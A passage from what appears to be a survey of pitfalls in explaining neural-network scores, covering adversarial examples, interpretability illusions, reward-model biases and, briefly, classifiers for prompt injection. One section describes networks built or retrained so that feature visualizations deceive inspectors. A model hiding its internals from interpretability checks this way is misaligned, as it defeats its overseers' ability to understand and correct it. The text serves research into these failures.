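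Overinterpretation is finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that have no meaningful content. One network correctly classified 95.2% of the complete test images and 94.8% of the images reduced to the 5% of pixels it depended on most. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than chance. Four people classified only 19.2% of the reduced images correctly, compared with about 94% when people see complete images.

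A mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence in classifying it might be meaningless. To check this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks correctly classified 95.0% of test images reduced in the same way, while networks trained and tested on random pixels reached 51%. The researchers conclude that the small subsets of pixels contain real statistical patterns that also hold on new images.

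The 95.0% is weaker evidence than it appears. The procedure favored pixels that supported the original network's answer, so the positions of the kept pixels could pass that answer on to the new network, much as Wallace's wrong labels passed on what his first network had learned. Carter and colleagues based the selection on the predicted class instead of the true one, which avoids giving away the true class when the original network is wrong. But the prediction was right about 95% of the time, so passing it on would be enough to produce the result.

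The subsets also depended on the network. When a second network of the same type, trained on complete photographs, classified the pixels selected for the first, it was right only 25.8% of the time. Different small patterns seem to be sufficient for different networks. Averaging several networks' outputs increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, which is consistent with the average requiring evidence that several of them can use.

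In larger photographs, some of the sufficient pixels were in recognizable places. A network could identify a traffic light from pixels in the sky, and the pixels sufficient to identify a giant panda included bamboo. A person who sees where the pixels are can understand these shortcuts. For the small images, there may be no shortcut that a person could understand, and an explanation method that always highlights the animal would hide this problem from the user.

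### How much of this people can see

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can guess the labels a network gives to nonsense images. In one experiment, 200 people looked at 48 images and chose between the network's label and a random label from another image. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. For 45 of the 48 images, most people chose the network's label.

A yellow blob may look more like a bagel than a pinwheel just because of its color, so the researchers also compared the network's first choice with its second, such as "bagel" with "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the images, a smaller share than before. In another version, people chose from all 48 labels, and the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

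People did better than chance even with images that resembled television static. For each label, they saw photographs of the object and picked the best match among eight static images. They matched each of the eight images to the network's label more often than the 12.5% expected by chance.

These results suggest that the images are less alien than they first appear, but much of the evidence is a count of how many people or images exceeded chance, not of how far they exceeded it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that Dujmović and colleagues argued that the agreement is weak and depends on the images and the design of the experiment. Guessing a label from a short list is also much easier than coming up with it.

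Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, studied perturbed photographs. They made the perturbations using ten networks, each behind a filter that imitates the blur at the edges of human vision. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and the 38 participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

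A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making a picture less clear. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also added the same perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but removed almost all of its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an airplane altered to look more like a dog to the networks. They chose the class favored by the perturbation significantly more than half the time.

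The changes were visible, at up to 40 brightness levels out of 255, and people with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues also note that some of the extra mistakes could occur because a perturbation covers important details. Without a time limit, people misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed images of cats and dogs and 8.9% of the controls.

Their own experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of the same photograph, one altered to look more like a cat to networks and the other to look more like a truck. In some trials, the researchers asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. If people had just picked the clearer or the more distorted picture, their choice would not have depended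 on the question.

With changes of just 2 levels, people chose the version that the perturbation favored 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable difference from 50%. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger changes influenced people more, and perturbations from networks that relied more on shape influenced them more than those from networks that relied more on texture.

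So people respond slightly to some patterns that networks detect, even when they would describe those patterns as noise. But a two-point shift in a forced choice would not let a doctor recognize such a pattern in a single photograph, let alone judge whether it indicates disease.

### Are adversarial examples illusions?

Elsayed and colleagues describe their images as a new class of illusions that people and networks share. Networks also reproduce some previously known illusions. In 2018, Eiji Watanabe and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frames of ordinary video, then gave it still pictures of the rotating snakes illusion, in which patterned disks seem to turn. The network predicted rotation for these pictures but not for similar ones that look still to people. In 2019, Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that networks trained to remove noise or blur from photographs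 reproduced some human illusions of brightness and color, though the result depended on the network's design.

Nobody trained these networks to imitate human mistakes. The results fit the idea that some illusions are side effects of adapting to natural images, which usually helps both people and networks. The results don't establish that people and networks make the mistake in the same way.

Most adversarial examples are only partly like illusions. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after a long inspection, but people usually recognize a perturbed cat once they have time to look. For a network, the standard perturbation adds a pattern that is associated with the wrong class in natural photographs. The network detects the pattern correctly but assigns the wrong class because of it, as with the ruler. Nakkiran's perturbations are more like illusions because they contain no such pattern,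 but they hardly affect other networks, whereas most people see the classic illusions.

An outlier score on a natural input differs from both because nobody has adjusted the input to produce it. Choosing the highest of a million scores also searches for an extreme response, but much less powerfully than adjusting every pixel. Adversarial examples therefore show that a network can give a confident score for a pattern people cannot see, but not how often this happens with natural outliers.

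### The same calculation as a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation tells the user what would have to change for an input to get a different score. If F is the network's score and s is the score the user wants to compare with, a computer can find a changed image x′ by minimizing

‖x′ − x‖² + λ × (F(x′) − s)²

The first term keeps the image close to the original, the second brings the score close to s, and λ sets the balance between them.

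An attacker who wants the score s can use the second term as the loss and limit the size of the change. Suppose the formula above produces a counterfactual at distance ε from the original. No other image within that distance can have a score closer to s, because its total would then be below the minimum. The counterfactual is therefore also the best attack of size ε. The two searches solve the same mathematical problem, except that the counterfactual search penalizes the size of the change and the attack limits it.

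This is a problem for anyone who hopes the smallest change will reveal the reason for a score. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, changing each by 0.03 lowers the score by 3, and the total distance is √(10,000 × 0.03²) = 3. Suppose that removing a ruler also lowers the score by 3 but changes 500 pixels by 0.6 each, a distance of √(500 × 0.6²), or about 13.4. A search for the nearest image with the lower score will return the faint change across the whole picture and leave the ruler in place.

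An adversarial example differs from a good counterfactual in that the network is wrong about the changed image. Elsayed and colleagues stress that adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause a mistake, and that the changes don't have to be invisible. If editing a picture of a melanoma lowers the score, the network has responded appropriately when the new picture realistically shows a harmless mole, but the picture is an adversarial example when it still shows a melanoma. The calculation alone can't distinguish the two for an outlier whose true class nobody knows.

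Engineers can get more readable counterfactuals by allowing only realistic images or changes that people can name, such as removing a ruler. But these restrictions may also exclude the pattern that the network used. Ilyas and colleagues similarly criticize methods that build human expectations into explanations, because these methods hide features that are predictive for the network. Making a change that people can name is still a good way to test a specific suspicion.

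### Buckner's three tests

Buckner proposed three ways to tell a real but unfamiliar feature from an artifact: find out where the feature comes from, check whether different methods also find it, and test whether changing it has effects in the world.

Early networks that generate images often produced faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to the step size with which one operation moved across the image, and a different operation reduced them. Buckner hopes researchers will similarly catalog the features that classifiers use and the design choices that produce them. He takes Goh's two types, ensembles and containments, as a beginning. He thinks scientists might want to keep ensembles, but can always replace a containment with the more useful feature inside it.

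People could easily recognize the checkerboards as errors because they know what a photograph should look like, but they don't know what the correct output would be when an unfamiliar feature is behind an outlier score. The catalog that Buckner wants would also have to cover many combinations of architecture, training method and data.

Sociologists use the term triangulation for checking whether different methods agree, as when they compare the results of several imperfect surveys. A feature that appears with many different kinds of network is less likely to be a product of any one of them. But Buckner argues that researchers don't know what to vary if they don't know which design choice produces an artifact. Networks can also agree because they learned the same shortcut, such as the ruler, from shared training data.

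Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a test of this kind by varying what the networks learned to do. Besides ordinary classification, they used three tasks that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what the networks had learned. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy obtained with normal images.

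In the worst of the four tasks, robust features kept 79% of the normal accuracy on the animals and vehicles, compared with 31% for non-robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and not truly useful. Their results are evidence against the idea that these features are as generally useful as visible shapes. But a pattern can be a reliable sign of a disease without helping a network fill in missing patches, so a feature that fails this test isn't necessarily an artifact.

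Buckner's last test is causal intervention, which checks whether people can use the feature to change something. He describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted that he was cycling through that forest, but taking medicine to stop it would not have changed the trees. But if biologists could produce a particular protein fold by altering a complex pattern that a network had found in proteins, they would have strong evidence that the pattern was real.

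Editing a ruler out of a photograph can reveal that the ruler caused the score, but it does not satisfy this test because the mole itself stays the same. The test can also reject useful signs. Dark pigment may be a real property of a melanoma, yet bleaching it would not cure the cancer. Buckner concedes that requiring successful intervention may be too strict, and that some sciences might have to rely on a pattern holding up in many different situations.

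## Evidence from inside the network

Most of the tests so far change the input and measure how the score responds. Researchers can also look for the feature behind an outlier in the activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and score. They can read every activation exactly, but there are thousands of them, with no labels to show what they represent.

Each of these numbers is the output of one unit, or neuron, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, a particular combination of units. The strength of a feature is the projection of the activations onto its direction. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are 2 and 1, the feature's strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

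### Three methods for finding a feature

Feature visualization produces a picture that strongly activates one unit or direction, using the same kind of search that Casper and colleagues used to reveal hidden triggers. If the picture is full of feathers, the researcher hypothesizes that the unit detects feathers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations x as

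x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m + ε

Each v is a direction of length one, and each f is the strength of that feature for the given input. The constant b is the same for all inputs, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there were activations, but only a few are active for any one input. Training minimizes the average of

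loss = ‖ε‖² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_m|)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features or strong ones, and λ sets the balance.

Suppose two units both have an activation of 1. The autoencoder could represent them with two features, one per unit, each of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or with a single diagonal feature of strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If the two units are usually active together, training favors the single feature. For the same reason, an autoencoder might merge rulers and melanomas into one feature if they nearly always appeared together. The loss has no term for whether people can name a feature or whether it affects the score. Researchers name features afterward, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

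Activation patching tests whether some part of the activations affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activations from this run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. With the first input as the source and the second as the target,

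effect = F(target with the source's activations in this component) − F(target)

where F is the score. If there is no natural source, researchers can set the activations to zero instead, which is called ablation. Patching thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate each effect by multiplying the change in the feature by the slope of the score. They average the slope over ten steps, as integrated gradients do, but with internal features in place of pixels.

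### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues combined these tools in a method called SHIFT and tested it on a classifier they had deliberately trained on misleading data. In the training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

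They first estimated which autoencoder features affected the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and found 67. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most and checked which words it made the language model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional step, they then retrained the classifier on the same misleading biographies with those features still removed. The table shows how often each classifier's answers matched the person's profession and gender in the balanced test set, and its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

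| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignores gender, its answers should match gender about 50% of the time. The original classifier clearly relied on gender. Removing the features almost ended this reliance and changed the classifier's answers on ordinary biographies in the predicted way, which is good evidence that it had used those features. The autoencoders were essential. When Marks and colleagues instead removed 55 individual neurons, chosen with the help of the balanced data, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%.

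The conditions were favorable, however, because the researchers had created the link with gender themselves and gendered language is easy to recognize. SHIFT requires a person to judge whether each feature is relevant to the task, which may be impossible for an unfamiliar feature behind an outlier score.

The autoencoders also failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and that remainder can contain features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialized for rare concepts and reported a further 1.7% increase in accuracy in predicting profession. The specialized autoencoders' additional features accounted for some of the variance that the general ones had missed.

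### Spurious features spread through image networks

Image networks may not encode a spurious feature in a separate part of the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied skin images in which colored patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They trained several networks on these images, then digitally inserted patches into test images of malignant lesions. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, recognized 57% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one.

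To find the neurons responsible, they made a GradCAM map for each neuron in the last layer before the classification and calculated

s-score = average of (highlighted pixels inside the patch / all highlighted pixels)

In ResNet-18, the s-scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons consistently focused on the patch and others on the lesion, but many switched between the two from image to image. Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 37% to only 40%.

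A method called deep feature re-weighting did much better. It leaves the neurons' responses unchanged and fits new weights from the last layer to the classes, using data in which every combination of diagnosis and patch is equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 71%. The method set 80% of the weights to zero, yet the average s-score hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.39, so it had mainly changed how the network combined its features without singling out the patch neurons. Pruning connections throughout the network raised the worst group's accuracy to 73% and lowered the average s-score to 0.18.

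In another experiment, Le and colleagues removed the connections that seemed to encode the patch. Within each diagnosis, the network then did about equally well with and without a patch. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so some of the removed connections had also helped it recognize cancer.

Vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and combine information across them, were harder to analyze. Le and colleagues found no clear group of patch neurons in the one they examined, ViT-B/16, and the average s-score was only 0.23. When the transformer processed a square showing the lesion, some of its components drew heavily on squares showing the colored patch. Re-weighting the last layer still raised the worst group's accuracy from 16% to 76%.

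The s-scores are only as reliable as the GradCAM maps, and in electrocardiogram tests by Arends and colleagues, a network didn't need most of what GradCAM highlighted. The accuracy figures in the re-weighting results don't depend on the maps, however. Those results suggest that finding a ruler feature among a network's activations is not enough to explain a high score, because the feature's effect depends on the weights that come after it.

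### Visualizations unrelated to normal behavior

Feature visualizations can be convincing even when they show something that has nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built such a unit on purpose. They took one unit that responds to feathers, F, and one that responds to donuts, D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during visualization. They then wired up a new unit, which works like this:

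A = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E)) + ReLU(D − k × E)

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the donut term is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0 and A equals D, so the visualization shows a donut even though the unit responds to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to rearrange the visualizations of a whole layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used a different method to make all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture without changing that network's accuracy. An inspector might notice the extra parts these networks needed, but in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues later produced similar deceptions by retraining a network without changing its architecture.

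Few analysts of an outlier score need to worry about sabotage, so the results on an unmodified network matter more. Geirhos and colleagues visualized the class units of a standard image network, then fed the visualizations back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, photographs of different classes score 0 and photographs of the same class score 1. The visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations for a cat visualization were no more similar to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

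A visualization shows, at best, the input that activates a unit most, which reveals little about the unit's response to other inputs. Suppose two units respond to the brightness of a single pixel, which runs from 0 to 1. One switches from 0 to 1 at a brightness of 0.01, and the other at 0.99. Both respond least to black and most to white, but at a brightness of 0.5, the first is fully active and the second is inactive. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing where a unit's response is highest and lowest cannot guarantee better predictions of its other responses than always guessing the midpoint of its range. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and testing those by other means.

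### A patch that creates its own pathway

Activation patching can give misleading evidence even though it measures an actual effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can succeed by activating a pathway the network was not using.

The problem arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a direction of length one, and p is the projection of the activations onto it, the patch is

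patched activations = target + (p_source − p_target) × v

Suppose a network has two activations and its output equals the second. The source has activations (1, 0) and the target has (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both. A researcher replaces the target's component along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, with the source's. The projections onto v are 1/√2 for the source and −1/√2 for the target, which differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the target. This changes the target's activations to (0, 1) and raises its output from 0 to 1.

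Patching along the diagonal changes the output because it carries the difference in the first activation over to the second. This makes the diagonal look like a feature that controls the output, but the source and target differ only in the first activation, which the output ignores. The second activation was 0 for both, so patching along either one alone would leave the output at 0. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

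An output of 1 matches neither of the original inputs here, which might alert the researcher. In a slightly larger network from the same paper, there is no such clue. This network turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. With a source input of 1 and a target input of −1, patching along the diagonal of the first two activations changes the target's activations from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output is then 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as the source's, although the third activation, which normally carries the signal, still has the target's value.

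Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They patched between versions with the two names in opposite order to try to make the model answer "John". They used an automatic search to find a direction in one layer's hidden units that reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7% on average. But patching all of that layer's hidden units at once increased the preference by 8%.

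To test for the illusion, they split the direction into two parts, one that the following weights map to zero and one that affects the output of those weights. Such a split is nearly always possible because the weights turn 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so they must map at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. As expected, the first part had no effect alone. The second part alone reduced the preference by only 13.5%, so most of the original effect depended on combining the two.

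Another direction, in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its results), passed this test. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make "John" the favorite on average. Without the ignored part, the reduction was still 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the definition for the three-activation network. Someone who described that network with rotated axes could call the diagonal the real feature and the third activation a mixture of disconnected and dormant parts. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to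 mix activations from different components, so Makelov and colleagues consider the distinction more meaningful there.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem that does not require an ignored direction. A language model's activations may contain one direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. In English, the subject's gender does not affect whether the verb is singular or plural. But a researcher searching for a feature that makes verbs plural after a female subject can find one by linking the two directions. Patching this feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes "are" more likely relative to "is".

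Sutter and colleagues found this feature in a language model with about a billion parameters. They call it a parasite feature because it relies on one direction to distinguish the inputs and a causally unrelated one to control the output. They also proved that such features exist under fairly general conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must control the output, and each group must be compact enough that patching within it doesn't change the output. There is then a linear transformation that links the two directions so that the combination passes the patching test, even if the network never connects them.

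Sutter and colleagues' second example was a plausible hypothesis about addition, unlike the idea that gender controls verbs in English. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one to the tens column. If a model does this too, then patching in the carry feature from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this feature in Llama 3.1 8B with the usual method, which only rotates the activations. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible transformation and found a feature that often changed the answer as predicted.

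To check whether the model used it, they then moved activations to many positions in the plane that the transformation had found and recorded the answer at each. One genuine feature was whether an ordinary subject was singular or plural. For this feature, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carry feature, all ordinary additions lay in a region where the answer did not change. The positions that raised or lowered the answer by 10 were off to the sides, at right angles to the line that separated carrying from not carrying.

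Removing the whole plane lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needed it. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of the model may have compensated, so this evidence is strong but not conclusive. They could also use the same separation between carrying and not carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do. The model might still represent the carry in some other way.

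Their definition is open to dispute because they give no exact test for whether two directions are causally unrelated. Still, it shows how an explanation of an outlier score could go wrong. Suppose an analyst believes that a network gave a mole an unusual score because it recognized a particular growth pattern. One direction in the activations may separate moles with the pattern from other moles, and some direction will surely raise the score. By combining these directions, the analyst could get a successful patch even if the network never uses the pattern.

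### Controls and false discoveries

One control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for attribution maps. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes such a comparison by Heap and colleagues. In several settings, autoencoders got similar average interpretability scores for random and trained networks. A feature with a neat description may therefore reflect structure that existed before training, such as patterns in the text.

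Chance is another source of error, because some of an autoencoder's thousands of features will seem related to any label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs. A knockoff is a random imitation of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. A classifier trained on the features and knockoffs together gives each a weight, and the method calculates

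W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A feature with no link to the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least t therefore indicates how many unrelated features win by at least t. The method finds the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the features with W of at least t. Like the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, this limits the expected share of false discoveries to q. Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active features in one layer of a small language model, using 4,096 examples from movie reviews labeled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, it kept 129 features.

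The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than a tenth of these 129 features could be false. The method does not limit how many real features it misses, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters of the features carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. The guarantee also holds only if the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features well enough to make each knockoff statistically interchangeable with its feature. Enkhbayar modeled this distribution as normal. One of the selected features was active for only about 5% of the inputs, which is far from normal, so the true error rate could be higher than 10%.

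Even with perfect knockoffs, the method tests whether a feature is linked to the labels in a dataset, not whether the network uses it. A ruler feature could pass the test if rulers are more common beside cancers in a collection of skin images.

### Predicting, steering and being used

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate three claims that researchers often make about the same feature: that it predicts something, that changing it steers the output, and that the network uses it. In the case with two activations, the first activation perfectly predicts which input the network received and the diagonal steers the output, but the network uses neither to produce its normal output.

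A feature that predicts a label should do so on new data, and researchers should compare it with a probe, a small classifier trained directly on the original activations. If they use a feature to steer the model, they should compare it with a simpler steering direction. In CLaS-Bench, a test of controlling the language of a model's answers, directions calculated from differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method using autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap.

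Showing that the network uses a feature is harder. If researchers replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they also delete the error term ε, which alone may change the score. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activations, which keeps ε in place. Researchers should also use naturally occurring values and test the disconnected and dormant parts of a direction separately. If removing a feature has no effect, the network may still use it, because another pathway can supply the same information.

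The profession classifier meets much of this standard because removing the gender features changed its answers to unaltered biographies. The classifier used those features even though they were spurious.

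## Tests of language-model scorers on every word and on new datasets

Language models read and write tokens (words, parts of words and other short strings) from a fixed list, so researchers can score every possible one-token answer to a question and see which answers score highest and lowest. They can't do the same for every possible photograph.

### How a reward model gets its scores

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number meant to measure how much people would like the answer. Developers use it to train chatbots by making high-scoring answers more likely, so a spurious feature in the reward model can also affect the chatbot.

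To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The usual Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Training minimizes the average −log(probability of the choice people made). If A scores 2 points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. As with softmax, only the difference between scores matters, so a score is meaningful only relative to the same model's scores for other answers to the same prompt.

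### Every token as an answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public ranking. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. The tokens include words in many languages, emoji and fragments of computer code.

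Two models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

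The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanities and words for violent crimes, but also to the harmless "pathologist". The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring words were mostly code fragments, which are bad answers to the question. Both models also gave some of their lowest scores to ordinary words for minority groups, such as Black people or gay people.

Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear unusually often in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, the words are a spurious feature, like the ruler beside the mole. Explaining the score for "love" would not have revealed this problem, because that answer doesn't contain any of these words. The problem was visible in the complete ranking, so no one had to suspect it first.

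### Asking for the worst thing

Many tokens scored low whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst thing ever, and a few scored high for both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". If a reward model stored only how good each thing is, asking for the worst would reverse the ranking, so these high scores must partly reflect something else.

The identity words may involve a similar effect at the other extreme. An automated search of one model for short, low-scoring answers found a word for Jewish people among the lowest-scoring answers to both "greatest" and "worst". The model seems to give a low score to any mention of the group, because if it were rating the group as bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to "worst".

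When Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing, scores varied more with the strength of positive words than with that of negative ones. When they asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models clearly showed the reversal. Developers usually ask people which answer is better, which the researchers think may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers.

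Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this for "best" and "greatest", so the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. Frequency still had a significant positive effect in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Being common should not make a word a better answer to any of these questions, so this looks like a spurious feature left over from learning to predict text.

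### Comparing the scores with human rankings

The scores alone don't show which of these preferences people share. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores with choices made on EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million such choices among more than 7,000 items. The researchers had each reward model score the same items as candidates for the greatest thing ever.

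They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.55 between two reward models (agreement on roughly 78% of pairs) and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking (roughly 65%). The models agreed with people less on the 100 items that people ranked lowest (0.08) than on the 100 ranked highest (0.19).

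| Item | Human rank | Average rank in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The last two rows are the strongest signs of a spurious feature, because the gaps are very large and training against harmful content is a likely cause. The gap for "Universe" is harder to interpret because the website's users saw pictures, answered a slightly different question, and are probably not representative of people in general. "Unconditional love" came first in five of the models, which fits common human values, but one model put "Sports bra" first. An engineer with only that model's scores could not have known how unusual that ranking was.

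### Preferences that come from the base model

Developers build a reward model by further training a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to this earlier training. They used 54 versions of the question, along with lists of words that psychologists associate with individual achievement or with relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and relationship words lower. The original language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words as answers.

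The researchers then trained their own reward models from both bases, using the same preference data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs. Models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

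With the same raters' choices but a different base model, a word other than "freedom" scores highest. The high score for "freedom" may therefore reflect something other than the raters' preferences, which a user could easily miss because freedom is a plausible human value.

Spurious features also affect the scores of longer answers, which reward models judge more often than one-word answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models scored correct answers above incorrect ones. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. On school mathematics problems, an older model gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave correct answers lower scores for being long, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected.

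To reduce such biases, Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for answers with and without the unwanted feature, took the difference as a direction p of length one, and removed it from each answer's activations h:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

This reduced the effects of length, expressed uncertainty and the position of the answer. It did not work well for biases toward answers that agree with the user or toward the writing style of particular language models. Those biases seem to involve more than one simple direction.

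### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers can't score every possible long text, so they rely on samples, and test samples often come from the same sources as the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how misleading this can be for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as harmful requests and instructions hidden in emails that an AI agent reads. The classifiers used the activations of a language model as it processed the prompt.

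Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well on them just by recognizing the dataset. For example, one harmless dataset consisted of emails from the company Enron, and a classifier could learn that anything formatted like those emails is safe.

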